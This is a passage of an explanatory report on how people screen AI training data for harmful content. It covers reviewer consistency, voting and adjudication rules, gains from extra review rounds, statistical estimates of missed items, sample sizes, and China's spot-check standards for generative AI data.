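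The order of the items could have a similar effect. A mild insult may seem worse after 20 recipes than after 20 death threats. Kern's experiment changed the order of the questions but not of the tweets, and Maurer and colleagues mention that their analysis leaves out the influence of item order. Giving each reviewer a different random order is an easy precaution that stops the same documents from always following the death threats, though it doesn't remove the effect.

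### Fatigue

There is only limited evidence that tired reviewers make more mistakes. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain why models did worse at predicting offence labels from people who had already judged up to 50 tweets for hate. If fatigue were the whole explanation, models should also have done worse at predicting hate labels when those came second, but they didn't.

Markiewicz's annotators had an average score on a standard workload questionnaire that was about a fifth higher in the last round than in the first, and they rated their own performance lower. They also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and were more certain of their answers. Agreement between them did not fall, so people can apparently feel more tired without labelling less consistently, at least over four weeks of fairly interesting work. The effect of reading thousands of violent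 posts could be very different.

A screening team could test this directly by spreading hidden items with known answers, like Tonneau's, throughout the day and comparing error rates in the first and last hours.

### Changes in a reviewer's own standard

Each of Markiewicz's 25 annotators labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Alpha averaged 0.44 between a person's first and second labels, not much higher than the 0.32 between different people. This means that people disagreed with their own earlier labels 56% as much as expected by chance, and with each other 68% as much. Much of the apparent difference of opinion between annotators may therefore come from individuals labelling inconsistently.

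Annotators assigned almost the same number of technique labels in the first round (1,821) as in the last (1,816), but on average only about 65% of a technique's labels were unchanged. A team that monitors only how much each reviewer removes would have missed these changes.

Some of the changes were probably improvements. Annotators often replaced a vague label with a more specific one. A language model given 30 example dialogues also predicted the labels of other dialogues slightly better when the examples came from the last round rather than an earlier one (a score of 0.536 rather than 0.521). But the same annotators had labelled those other dialogues between the two rounds, so the model may have done better because their labelling habits had settled, whether or not those habits were good.

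People's agreement with their own labels probably declines as the gap between readings grows. Markiewicz and colleagues cite a 2023 study of hate speech labels in which Abercrombie and colleagues observed this decline. Even someone who knows the categories well can label inconsistently. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who labelled passages of three Sumerian myths three times, weeks to months apart, using a scheme the expert had designed. Kappa between the readings was only 0.17 to 0.29. This was one person reading harmless texts, so the exact figures are weak evidence about screening.

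Self-consistency can be even lower when the content is harmful. *AUTALIC* (2024), which presents a dataset of hostile language about autistic people, tested several labelling schemes in preliminary studies. Annotators' agreement with themselves averaged −0.06, slightly worse than chance. It rose to 0.21 in the final dataset, which the paper calls a major improvement, but that still leaves a lot of doubt about any single label.

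### When a new reviewer joins

Agreement fell sharply between two rounds of Baes and colleagues' stigma project. In the second round, two psychology researchers and a professor had an AC1 of 0.62. In the third, a PhD student replaced the professor, and AC1 fell to 0.22. The share of texts on which all three agreed fell from 62% to 39%.

The third round also had different texts and a new written rule, which told reviewers to distinguish texts that display stigma from those that only discuss it. Neither change seems to be the main cause of the fall in agreement, because the two returning reviewers agreed with each other about as well as before (AC1 0.52, then 0.49). Baes and colleagues attribute the fall to the newcomer, who flagged 67% of the texts, while the returning reviewers flagged 30% and 25%.

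The newcomer might seem to have been labelling carelessly, but the published percentages are detailed enough to work out how the flags overlapped.

| Pair | Texts each flagged | Texts both flagged | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning reviewers 1 and 2 | 45 and 37 | 18 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Newcomer and reviewer 1 | 100 and 45 | 38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Newcomer and reviewer 2 | 100 and 37 | 35 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

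The newcomer flagged 38 of reviewer 1's 45 texts and 35 of reviewer 2's 37. Flagging 100 texts at random would have caught about 30 and 25. So the newcomer mostly recognised the texts the others found harmful, but had a much lower threshold and flagged more than 40 texts that neither of them had. The returning reviewers, who look reliable on AC1, flagged only 18 of the same texts. By Cohen's kappa, reviewer 2 agreed with the newcomer as well as with reviewer 1.

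Baes and colleagues settled disputes by discussion. If they had used a majority vote, between 55 and 59 of the 150 texts would have counted as stigmatising, and the newcomer's vote would have been decisive in roughly 40 of those. Replacing one reviewer out of three can therefore change a dataset substantially. The simplest safeguard is to have newcomers label a batch whose labels the team has already agreed on, and to compare how much they flag with how much the team flagged before they start on new items.

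### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers have long disagreed about what to do with results like these. Some treat disagreement mainly as error, which teams should reduce by training reviewers and taking a vote. *HateDay* (2024), the earlier paper on Tonneau's tweets, takes this approach. Each annotator practised on 100 posts and had to follow long guidelines strictly, and the majority label was final. Tonneau and colleagues argue that independent reviews, training and clear guidelines can minimise human error.

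*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that people often disagree because a text has several plausible readings or because they hold different views, and that researchers should keep this variation in the data. Maurer and colleagues apply the point to harmful language, arguing that if women consistently react differently to certain slurs, a majority vote should not erase the difference.

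DIVE supports the second view less strongly than it seems to. Each image already had labels from five people trained on a safety policy. Judged against the ratings of 637 untrained people, these trained reviewers missed more of the harmful images about bias than of the explicit or violent ones. However, Rastogi and colleagues had favoured images that the original submitter called unsafe and most trained reviewers called safe, so many misses were to be expected. The two groups also answered different questions, since the trained reviewers applied a policy and the untrained raters gave their opinions. The result is a good reason to check whether a policy covers bias properly, but it doesn't show that the trained reviewers applied theirs badly.

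A team cleaning a corpus must keep or remove each document, even when reviewers disagree. Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only one reviewer in ten would recognise. If three randomly chosen reviewers read it, the chance that at least two flag it is under 3%. A majority vote would nearly always keep the post, and if one reviewer did recognise the insult, the team would record that reviewer's flag as a mistake.

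Removing everything with even one flag raises the chance of catching the insult to 27%, but it also removes many more harmless posts. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the team would lose about 14% of its harmless posts, compared with 0.7% under a majority vote. The rule may also remove harmless posts by the people it should protect. Maurer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, in which more conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more toxic than others did, and anti-Black posts as less toxic. If one flag is enough, such annotators could get many harmless posts in African American English deleted.

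Neither voting rule helps in the other 73% of cases, where nobody on the panel recognises the insult. Only reviewers who know the code can catch these cases, which is the most practical argument for a varied team.

The case for treating disagreement as information is strongest when the dissenting reviewer knows something the others don't. Whether a phrase is a coded insult is a question of fact, and two people who have never heard it shouldn't outvote one who has. The adjudicator therefore needs to see the reason for each flag as well as the number of flags. When reviewers all understand a post but disagree about whether it is bad enough to remove, the written rule should settle the matter. A reviewer who keeps applying a personal standard instead is making errors, even if they sincerely believe in that standard.

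Before interpreting a disagreement, a team should also check that it is stable. Rahman and colleagues argue that self-consistency is especially useful for subjective tasks, because each person should give the same answer when asked again, even if others disagree. If a reviewer flags a post in March and again in May while two colleagues keep it both times, the difference is probably real and worth investigating. If the reviewer's own answer changes, as it often did in Markiewicz's study, the flag is weak evidence about the post or about who it might harm.

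## How much does another round of review add?

A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 items, 200 of them harmful. Each reviewer catches 80% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If one reviewer reads everything and the team removes every flagged item, it removes 160 harmful items and leaves 40. It also removes 490 of the 9,800 harmless items.

Now suppose a second, equally accurate reviewer reads all 10,000 items without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The team could remove every item that either of them flagged. A harmful item then stays only if both reviewers miss it, which happens to 4% of harmful items (20% × 20%), or 8 items. But the team also removes every harmless item that either reviewer flags by mistake, about 956 in all, nearly twice as many as before.

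The team could instead remove only the items that both reviewers flagged. It would then wrongly remove only about 25 harmless items. But both reviewers catch a harmful item only 64% of the time, so 72 harmful items would stay. That is more than a single reviewer would have left, even though the team paid for twice as much reading.

The team could also send disagreements to an adjudicator. The two reviewers disagree about 995 items, of which 64 are harmful. If the adjudicator has the same error rates as the reviewers, 21 harmful items in total stay in the data and the team wrongly removes 71 harmless ones.

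| Rule | Items read | Harmful items left | Harmless items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10,000 | 40 | 490 |
| Remove if either reviewer flags | 20,000 | 8 | 956 |
| Remove if both reviewers flag | 20,000 | 72 | 25 |
| Adjudicator settles disagreements | 20,995 | 21 | 71 |

Only adjudication improves on the single reviewer in both of the last two columns. A real adjudicator would probably do worse than this, because disputed items tend to be difficult.

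Breast screening is similar, in that two radiologists look for a rare target among mostly healthy images. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes 815 women whose mammograms two readers disagreed about. After discussing each case, the unit recalled 312 of the women for further tests and found 40 cancers. Under the either-flag rule, the unit would also have recalled the other 503, but these figures don't show how many of them had a cancer that the discussion missed.

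Both of the simpler rules work without the second reviewer reading every item. For the either-flag rule, the second reviewer can read only the 9,350 items that the first one kept. This is serial screening, and it gives the same result. For the both-flag rule, the second reviewer needs to check only the 650 items that the first one flagged. A team that mainly worries about losing good text could therefore get most of the benefit of a second review by having someone check the deletions.

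The example's error rates are plausible for people looking for something rare. Medical researchers who write a systematic review try to find every study on a question, and they begin by screening thousands of abstracts for the few that are relevant. For one such review, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, an online crowd screened 10,198 records. The review team eventually judged 123 of them eligible. The crowd found 109 of those, or 89%, and also flagged 586 of the ineligible records, about 6%.

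### Each round finds less

Under serial screening, later rounds have fewer harmful items to find but almost as many harmless ones to remove by mistake. If the example's error rates stay the same, four rounds go like this:

| Round | Harmful items removed | Harmless items removed | Harmless items lost per harmful item removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 490 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 466 | 15 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 442 | about 70 |
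| 4 | 1.3 | 420 | about 330 |

The second round is worth running only if the team would give up 15 harmless items to remove one harmful item. That trade is obviously worth making for sexual images of children but probably not for mild swearing, so a team screening for both could run the second round only for the first category.

Telling a single reviewer to flag more readily would produce some of the same gain as a second round. In the stigma project, the new reviewer flagged 67% of the texts and caught most of what the two returning reviewers flagged. A finding that double review caught more harmful items is therefore hard to interpret without the number of false removals.

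### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The figures so far assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that no reviewer can recognize 20 of the 200 harmful items, perhaps because they refer to an event that nobody on the team has heard of. To catch 160 items as before, each reviewer must now find 89% of the other 180. Two rounds under the either-flag rule then leave 22 harmful items instead of 8. A third round leaves about 20, and further rounds cannot remove those.

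Reviewers can share false alarms too. If half of each reviewer's 490 false flags fall on the same 245 harmless items, such as frank medical pages, the both-flag rule wrongly removes about 251 items instead of 25, while the either-flag rule wrongly removes about 729 instead of 956. The more mistakes two reviewers share, the closer the results of the two rules come to those of a single reviewer.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) gives figures that allow a rough check of how independent two readers are. In part of the Dutch breast screening programme, a team of 13 radiologists read 99,013 mammograms twice, the second time without knowing the first reader's opinion. The programme recalled every woman either reader flagged.

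| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |

The first reader wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the healthy women. The second reader added 530 false alarms, but would have added about 2,260 if they had wrongly flagged women at the same rate and independently of the first. The second reader may have been more cautious, but the same team did both readings, so it's more likely that the two readers often suspected the same harmless shadows. The second reading produced 6 or 7 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 15 false removals per harmful item in the second round of the worked example.

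It is harder to tell whether the readers also missed the same cancers. An additional check at the time of screening found 6 more cancers, and another 162 were found before the next screening. If all of these were visible on the original images, the first reader found 71% of the cancers, and an equally good, independent second reader would have found about 178 more. The actual second reader found 82. But some of the 162 probably grew after the screening. If none of them was visible at the time, the second reader found nearly all the visible cancers that the first had missed.

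The readers were not completely independent, because both could see whether the technician who took the images would have recalled the woman. Coolen and colleagues also warn that radiologists might read differently if they knew that nobody would read after them. Similarly, a first-round reviewer may take less care because there will be a second round.

In the additional check, a kind of third round, a supervising radiologist looked again only at images that the technician had found suspicious and both readers had passed. This led to 22 recalls, 6 of which (27%) found cancer, compared with 13% of the second reader's additional recalls. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a late round should concentrate on items that somebody has already doubted.

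### Lapses and blind spots

Another look would probably correct a miss caused by a lapse of attention, but not one caused by a reviewer's blind spot. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, devised a way to distinguish the two. People searched 300 displays for a letter T among many Ls, and saw each display twice. If misses are random lapses, the share of targets that a person misses both times should equal the miss rate on the first viewing multiplied by the miss rate on the second. If the person always misses the same targets, that share should equal the smaller of the two rates.

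When the letters were white on plain grey, the results matched random lapses almost exactly. When the letters varied in brightness and the background was noisy, people missed the hard-to-see targets more consistently. Finding a letter is much simpler than understanding a post, so the proportions won't carry over to screening, but the distinction between random lapses and consistent misses should. A tired reviewer who skips a slur in a long, dull forum archive would probably notice it on another day, but one who takes an ironic post literally will probably do so again. Another round helps with irony only if it includes someone who reads the text differently.

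People may also miss more harmful items when those items are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Several later experiments have replicated this effect. It matters for serial screening because the first round lowers prevalence, from 2% to 0.4% in the worked example. If this reduced the second group's recall from 80% to 60%, 16 harmful items would stay in the data instead of 8. Mixing some removed items back in would keep the second group used to finding harmful items, and it also helps to hide the first round's decisions.

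*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* mentions two experiments on reducing such misses. In a laboratory version of mammogram reading, two observers missed significantly fewer targets than one. In the other, observers who each searched for a different type of target missed fewer rare targets than observers who searched for all types at once. A screening team could try the same with its second round. If it screens for bias, violence, sexual content and personal data, each of the two reviewers could read everything for two of those categories instead of all four. The amount of reading would be the same, but each category would have only one reader, so the team would need to test whether the narrower task raises recall enough to make up for that.

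### Estimating how many harmful items remain

When two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their finds gives a rough estimate of how many harmful documents both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimated total is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of documents both found. Reviewers A and B each flagged 20 of the same 1,000 documents, and 10 of those documents were the same, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together they found 30, so both missed about 10.

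Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show that this simple formula misleads when numbers are small. If A and B had flagged exactly the same 20 documents, it would put the number of misses at zero, although both could easily have overlooked something. If they had shared no flags, it would put the total at infinity. For two people who each try to find everything, Webster and Kemp derive a better estimate:

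expected misses = (a + 1)(b + 1) / m

Here a is the number of items that only A found, b the number that only B found, and m the number that both found. For the 1,000 documents, this gives 11 × 11 / 10, or about 12 misses. Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 8. A larger overlap makes the estimate much more precise. Webster and Kemp apply the formula to a medical literature review in which one author found 177 relevant papers, the other found 265, and 171 were on both lists. The estimate is 3.9 missed papers, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

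The method assumes that every item on the lists is harmful, and the estimate can be badly wrong if some aren't. In the worked example, each reviewer flags 650 items, 490 of them harmless, and the two lists share about 153. With these raw flags, the simple formula estimates about 2,770 harmful items, when there are only 200. If someone first checks the flags and deletes the false ones, each list has 160 items, they share 128, and the formula gives exactly 200. For A and B, the estimate of 40 holds only if all 30 flagged documents are harmful. If only the 10 that both flagged are harmful, the simple formula gives a total of 10 and no misses.

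The method also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all harmful items are equally easy to find. If 20 harmful items are invisible to both reviewers, each reviewer finds 160 harmful items and they share about 142, which gives an estimated total of 180 that leaves out the invisible items. Webster and Kemp warn that searchers in this position will overestimate their accuracy, but argue that a lower bound on the number of misses is still better than no estimate.

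### Estimating from falling removals

In serial screening, the two groups' removals don't overlap, because the second group never sees what the first group removed. A team can still learn something from how quickly removals fall from one round to the next. Biologists do this with fish they catch and remove from a stream. *Stream Fish Population Estimates by Mark-and-Recapture and Depletion Methods* (Lockwood and Schneider, 2000), a chapter of a Michigan fisheries manual, gives the formula.

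Suppose N harmful items are present at the start and each round catches the same share, p, of whatever is still there. The first round removes C1 = pN and the second removes C2 = p(N − C1). Solving these two equations gives

N = C1² / (C1 − C2)

If the first round removes 20 harmful items and the second removes 10, then the estimated original total, N, is 400 / 10 = 40, and the estimated share caught in each round, p, is 50%. The two rounds have removed 30 items, so about 10 remain. The manual's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 11, so the approximate 95% range for N is 18 to 62. The low end is impossible because the team has already removed 30.

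This is the same answer that A and B's overlap gave, because they flagged equally many documents. If B had reviewed only the documents that A kept, B would have removed the 10 it flagged that A had missed, so the removals would have been 20 and then 10. The two methods give different answers when one reviewer is better than the other. If B had flagged 30 documents, still including 10 of A's, the overlap method would give a total of 60. Serial screening would have removed 20 and then 20, and the formula would divide by zero.

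The removal method requires every harmful item to be equally easy to catch and the share caught to stay constant from one round to the next. Reviewers must also put the same effort into each round and use the same criteria. With only two rounds, nobody can check whether the share stayed constant. Lockwood and Schneider show how much this can matter with an example in which biologists mark and release 100 fish, then catch 80, of which 10 have marks. The overlap method estimates 744 fish in the stream. Treating the same catches as removals of 100 fish and then the 70 unmarked ones gives only 333. Their manual also calls the two-round estimate quite unreliable when each round catches 20% or less.

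In screening, each round will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining harmful items than the one before, because the first round takes the obvious items and leaves the subtle ones. Suppose the first group catches 160 of 200 harmful items and the second catches only half of the remaining 40. The formula estimates a total of 183, which would leave 3 items uncaught, but 20 actually remain. A similar problem occurs in counting fish, which learn to avoid the electric current that biologists use to catch them. Lockwood and Schneider cite a Norwegian study which suggested that this had led to underestimates of up to 50%.

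A third round partly tests whether each round catches the same share of the remaining harmful items. If it does, removals should fall by the same proportion each time, for example from 20 to 10 to 5. If they go from 20 to 10 to 9, the later rounds are catching a smaller share, or the reviewers have changed their standard. Even a constant proportion would not show whether any harmful items remain that no reviewer can recognise. If a team has the choice, independent double review gives it more information, because it can calculate both estimates from the same decisions and compare them.

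### What trials of double screening found

Medical researchers have directly compared single and double review. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 280 people screened 2,000 abstracts from two published literature reviews. The researchers compared these people's decisions with those made in the original reviews. Each abstract received about 12 decisions, which the researchers used to calculate how well one reviewer and two reviewers did.

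| | Relevant studies found | Irrelevant studies correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 86.6% | 79.2% |
| Two reviewers | 97.5% | 68.7% |

Two reviewers found more relevant studies than one but also let in more irrelevant ones, as expected if a single vote was enough to include an abstract. Under that rule, if the reviewers' errors were completely independent, two reviewers would have found 98.2% of the relevant studies and excluded 62.7% of the irrelevant ones. The actual figures are fairly close to these, though reviewers seem to have made some of the same mistakes, especially in which irrelevant studies they included.

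With these error rates, the second reviewer in the 10,000-item example would reduce the number of harmful items left from 27 to 5, but would increase the number of harmless items removed from about 2,040 to about 3,070. The team would lose about 47 harmless items for each additional harmful one it removed. A false positive does little harm in a literature review, because someone reads the full paper next and can still reject it, but a harmless item removed from a dataset stays out unless the team checks the removals.

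Other studies found smaller gains. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers four evaluations, with 23 screenings by nine people. Single reviewers missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. The six experienced reviewers missed a median of 3%, and the three less experienced ones missed 13%. One of those three missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies in one review.

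A second reviewer may therefore add very little or a great deal, depending on the first reviewer, and a team can't know which without testing. Even experienced reviewers can be inconsistent. One missed 3% of the relevant studies in one set of abstracts, 5% in another and 21% in a third. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suggest that vague research questions may also have caused misses, since the review with the most narrowly defined question had the best results. If the same is true of harmful content, improving the criteria may help more than adding another round of review.

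Most of these figures probably understate the misses, because the evaluations mainly treated the result of double screening as correct, so a study that both reviewers overlooked doesn't count as missed. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, their analysis of 25 medical reviews. They found that 10.8% of individual decisions disagreed with the final list of included studies, but they couldn't count abstracts that both reviewers wrongly excluded. They add that some errors may be unavoidable because the abstract leaves out necessary information, which would mislead a second reviewer as easily as the first.

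Whether a decision needs a second reviewer also depends on the reason for it. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* examined 325 eligible papers that two people had each screened. In 56 cases, one reviewer had wrongly excluded the paper, so relying on a single reviewer would have lost 8.6% of the papers on average. But none of the wrong exclusions were for any of five clear-cut reasons, such as the paper being a review article or not involving human research. A team screening training data could similarly let one reviewer decide whether a page contains a card number, and use a second for questions such as whether a joke demeans a group.

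The medical trials are good evidence that a second reader catches many ordinary oversights, but much weaker evidence about how many harmful items two readers would still miss. In both literature screening and harmful content review, people read short texts quickly and look for a small minority, which was about 5% of the records in Wang's reviews and about 1% in the review of social anxiety. But whether a paper reports a drug trial is usually a matter of fact, and reviewers who disagree can check the full text. Reviewers of harmful content disagree more about values and context, so two reviewers from similar backgrounds are more likely to miss the same items. Literature reviewers may also find a missed study later in another paper's reference list, but reviewers of training data have no similar way to find a missed harmful document.

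### Read more items or read them again?

Teams with a fixed budget must choose between reading more items and rereading the same ones. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested this choice with 12,000 labels. One of their four tasks was training classifiers to recognise offensive statements, so their experiment is among the more relevant ones for screening.

They used existing datasets with several labels per example and simulated different ways of allocating the labeling budget. In the simplest, 12,000 examples had one label each. In another, 4,000 examples had three labels each and the majority decided. In a third, 10,000 examples had one label each. A model trained on these picked out the 1,000 that looked most likely to be mislabeled, and those received two more labels each. The researchers tried several methods of picking the 1,000, and the scores below are for the one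 that worked best overall.

| Use of 12,000 labels | Average score for detecting offensive statements |
|---|---|
| 12,000 examples labelled once | 81.5 |
| 4,000 examples labelled three times | 80.4 |
| 10,000 labelled once, 1,000 of them corrected | 81.6 |

Labelling everything three times did worst, as it did on the other three tasks. Correcting likely errors did about as well as labelling more examples, since the scores differed by only 0.1 and the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.5. The choice of examples to correct did matter. The medium-sized of three models scored 81.6 when the researchers corrected suspicious examples and 80.9 when they corrected the same number chosen at random.

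Chen and colleagues also trained models on all 12,000 examples with the best available labels, which far exceeded the budget because most came from several people. The average score was 82.0, only half a point above single labels, so the extra opinions helped very little, at least for this classifier.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about evaluating machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the systems' output, and the researchers ranked the systems by these marks. They simulated many small studies from nearly 140,000 ratings and checked how often systems that differed significantly in one study came out in the same order in another. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Differences between documents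 caused more noise than differences between raters.

Both results depend on errors averaging out. A classifier can learn from 12,000 labels even if some are wrong, and a ranking can stay the same despite one harsh rating. But when a team cleans a dataset, each harmful item it misses stays in the data, however many other items it judges correctly. The experiments are therefore a good guide for teams that label examples to train a filter, and Riley's result may also help with spot checks, where the aim is an average. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that a stable ranking may still be wrong.

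While some items remain unread, reading them removes more harmful content than rereading others. Suppose the team in the worked example can do only 10,000 readings. If it reads every item once, it removes 160 harmful items. If it reads half the items twice and removes whatever either reviewer flags, it removes 96, and the 100 harmful items in the other half remain. False removals are almost the same, at 490 with single readings and 478 with double readings. A second round makes sense once the first has covered everything, or for a category so harmful that the team would rather clear it thoroughly from one source than partly from all.

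A direct test of extra rounds would need correct labels that don't come from the reviewers under test. A team could have specialists label 5,000 random items, with time to look up references and consult people from the groups concerned. It could then randomly assign ordinary reviewers to screen the same items under each decision rule, and count misses and false removals. At 2% prevalence, the sample would contain only about 100 harmful items, which is enough to distinguish 80% recall from 96%, but not 93% from 96%. Adding harmful items would make the comparison more precise, but reviewers may miss fewer harmful items when they see them more often, so the test should include at least one group that works at the dataset's real prevalence.

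## How much must people read when a dataset is too large to read in full?

Nobody can read all of a large pretraining corpus. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a trillion tokens of English is roughly 750 billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take 50 million hours, or 25,000 years for a person who reads 2,000 hours a year.

Ten full-time reviewers could read about 300 million words in a year, or 0.04% of that corpus. If the average document has 500 words, that is 600,000 documents. This is far too few to clean the corpus by hand, but more than enough to estimate how much harmful content it contains, provided the team chooses the documents properly.

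### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. The first 4,000 documents in a file are not a random sample, because they may all come from one website.

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of items in the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If p is the harmful share and n is the number of items sampled, the 95% margin of error is about

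1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 4% of a dataset is harmful, reading a random sample of 4,000 items gives an estimate of that share with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the dataset has a million items or a billion. Halving the margin requires reading four times as many items.

If reviewers read n random items and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of the dataset is harmful. This is because, if a fraction p of the dataset is harmful, the chance that all n items are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For a sample of 3,000 items, the limit is about 0.1%.

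The table applies these formulas to 500-word documents and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| What the team wants to know | Documents to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful share near 4%, to within 0.6 points | 4,000 | 133 hours |
| The same share, to within 0.3 points | 16,000 | 533 hours |
| Whether the share is below 0.1%, if reviewers find nothing | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Whether it is below one in a million, if reviewers find nothing | 3 million | 50 working years |
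| Which documents in a trillion-token corpus are harmful | 1.5 billion | 25,000 working years |

A stratified sample divides the dataset into groups, such as websites or languages, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 95% of a dataset comes from a news archive in which 1% of documents are harmful, and 5% comes from a forum in which 40% are. A simple random sample of 1,000 documents would include only about 50 from the forum, so the estimate of the forum's harmful share would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Sampling 500 documents from each source would reduce that margin to about 4 points.

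The team must then weight the results by each source's share of the dataset. Reviewers would find about 5 harmful news articles and 200 harmful posts, or 20.5% of the sample, but the forum is only a twentieth of the dataset. The correct estimate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or just under 3%.

### A clip from every recording

Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025), in *Seamless Interaction*, used a form of stratified sampling on more than 14,000 hours of raw video. The recordings show pairs of people talking or playing games, and Meta uses them to train models that animate avatars. One person would need about seven working years to watch everything once, which the researchers considered infeasible. Instead, they drew random 30-second clips from each video so that a person would see at least part of every one.

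Reviewers checked the clips for personal information, offensive material and technical faults, while AI models checked every minute of footage. The team removed every interaction in which a reviewer or a model flagged sensitive material, several hundred hours in all.

How much a clip reveals depends on the kind of problem. An offensive logo on someone's hat is probably visible throughout, so almost any clip will show it. A phone number read out once is easy to miss. Interactions in the released dataset last just under four minutes on average, so one clip covers about 13% of an interaction but less than 1% of an hour-long session. Agrawal and colleagues don't make clear whether a "video" was an interaction or a whole session, or how many clips they drew from each video.

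A moderator had also listened to each session as it took place, with instructions to have personal details and sensitive topics cut from the recording. But the moderators' main job was to note when each conversation began and ended. Even after the team tried to correct these notes, errors in them affected about 10% of interactions, so the moderators probably also missed some remarks that should have been cut.

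Agrawal and colleagues do not report how many people reviewed the clips, how much the reviewers agreed, or what share of clips they flagged. That share would have been especially useful because the clips were random, so it could have served as an estimate for all the footage. The hours of footage removed can't replace it, since they include the models' false alarms and don't separate offensive material from personal information.

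### China's rules for spot checks

China has official numbers for checks of this kind. The main document is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

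Two companion standards took effect on the same day. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers training data in more detail, and the other covers labelling.

"GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, and in *Cybersecurity technology* the sales catalogue ChineseStandard.net lists the labelling standard as recommended. However, according to its introduction, the main standard supports the official filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion. A company that ignored it would probably find it harder to launch a chatbot. CSET's editors still doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition between its AI companies.

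Under the rules, a company must check a random sample from each proposed source before collecting data, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must repeat the check on the data it collects, then filter all training data. Finally, spot checks of the filtered data measure the pass rate, which is the share of sampled items free of the listed harms.

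| What is checked | Size of the sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Each type of data, by people | At least 4,000 items | Pass rate of at least 96% |
| Each type of data, by software | At least 10% of the data | Pass rate of at least 98% |
| Fine-tuning data, after filtering | At least 10%, or 1,000 items | No known harmful content |

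The main standard gives the 96% and 98% figures in an appendix marked "for reference". The training-data standard has the same figures in its main text, but with samples drawn from all training data together. If a company uses text, images, audio and video, people check at least 16,000 items under the main standard's method, 4,000 of each type. Under the training-data standard, they could check 4,000 in total, and only about 40 of those would be images if images make up 1% of the data.

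The per-source limit doesn't require anyone to read the data, because a company can check a source with keywords or a classifier. It also sets no minimum sample size. If a company checks 100 random pages from a site where 8% are harmful, it will find five or fewer harmful pages about 18% of the time and accept the site. Assessors later review a random 10% or more of the company's records of these checks, but a small sample leaves them little to examine.

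The definition of a source creates another gap, because a source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. In the earlier example, the forum would fail if the company collected it directly, because 40% of its posts are harmful. If someone had combined the forum and the news archive into an open-source dataset, the whole dataset might count as one source with a harmful share of just under 3%, and it would pass.

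The limits before and after filtering are also close together. If 5% of a company's data is harmful on arrival, its filter has to find only about a fifth of the harmful items to reach a pass rate of 96%. The standard requires companies to filter all their data, but this test would not show whether they filter it well.

The software check adds little certainty, even though it covers a huge amount of data. Ten per cent of a billion items is 100 million, so sampling error is negligible and nearly all the remaining error comes from the software. The rules on content filtering do not stop a company from filtering its data with a classifier and then using the same classifier for the check. The filtered data would have a pass rate of 100%, however many harmful items the classifier missed.

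An oversensitive classifier could have the opposite effect. At the 4.7% flag rate in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Dolma 3 would fail the 98% test, even though many of those flags were probably wrong.

### Who labels and who checks the labels

The Chinese rules on human review are stricter for labelled examples than for pretraining text. The main standard requires at least one reviewer to approve every safety label, meaning a label that developers use to train a model to respond more safely. The labeller and the reviewer in a task must be different people, and both must complete training and pass a test on the relevant laws, the labelling rules and how to identify risks.

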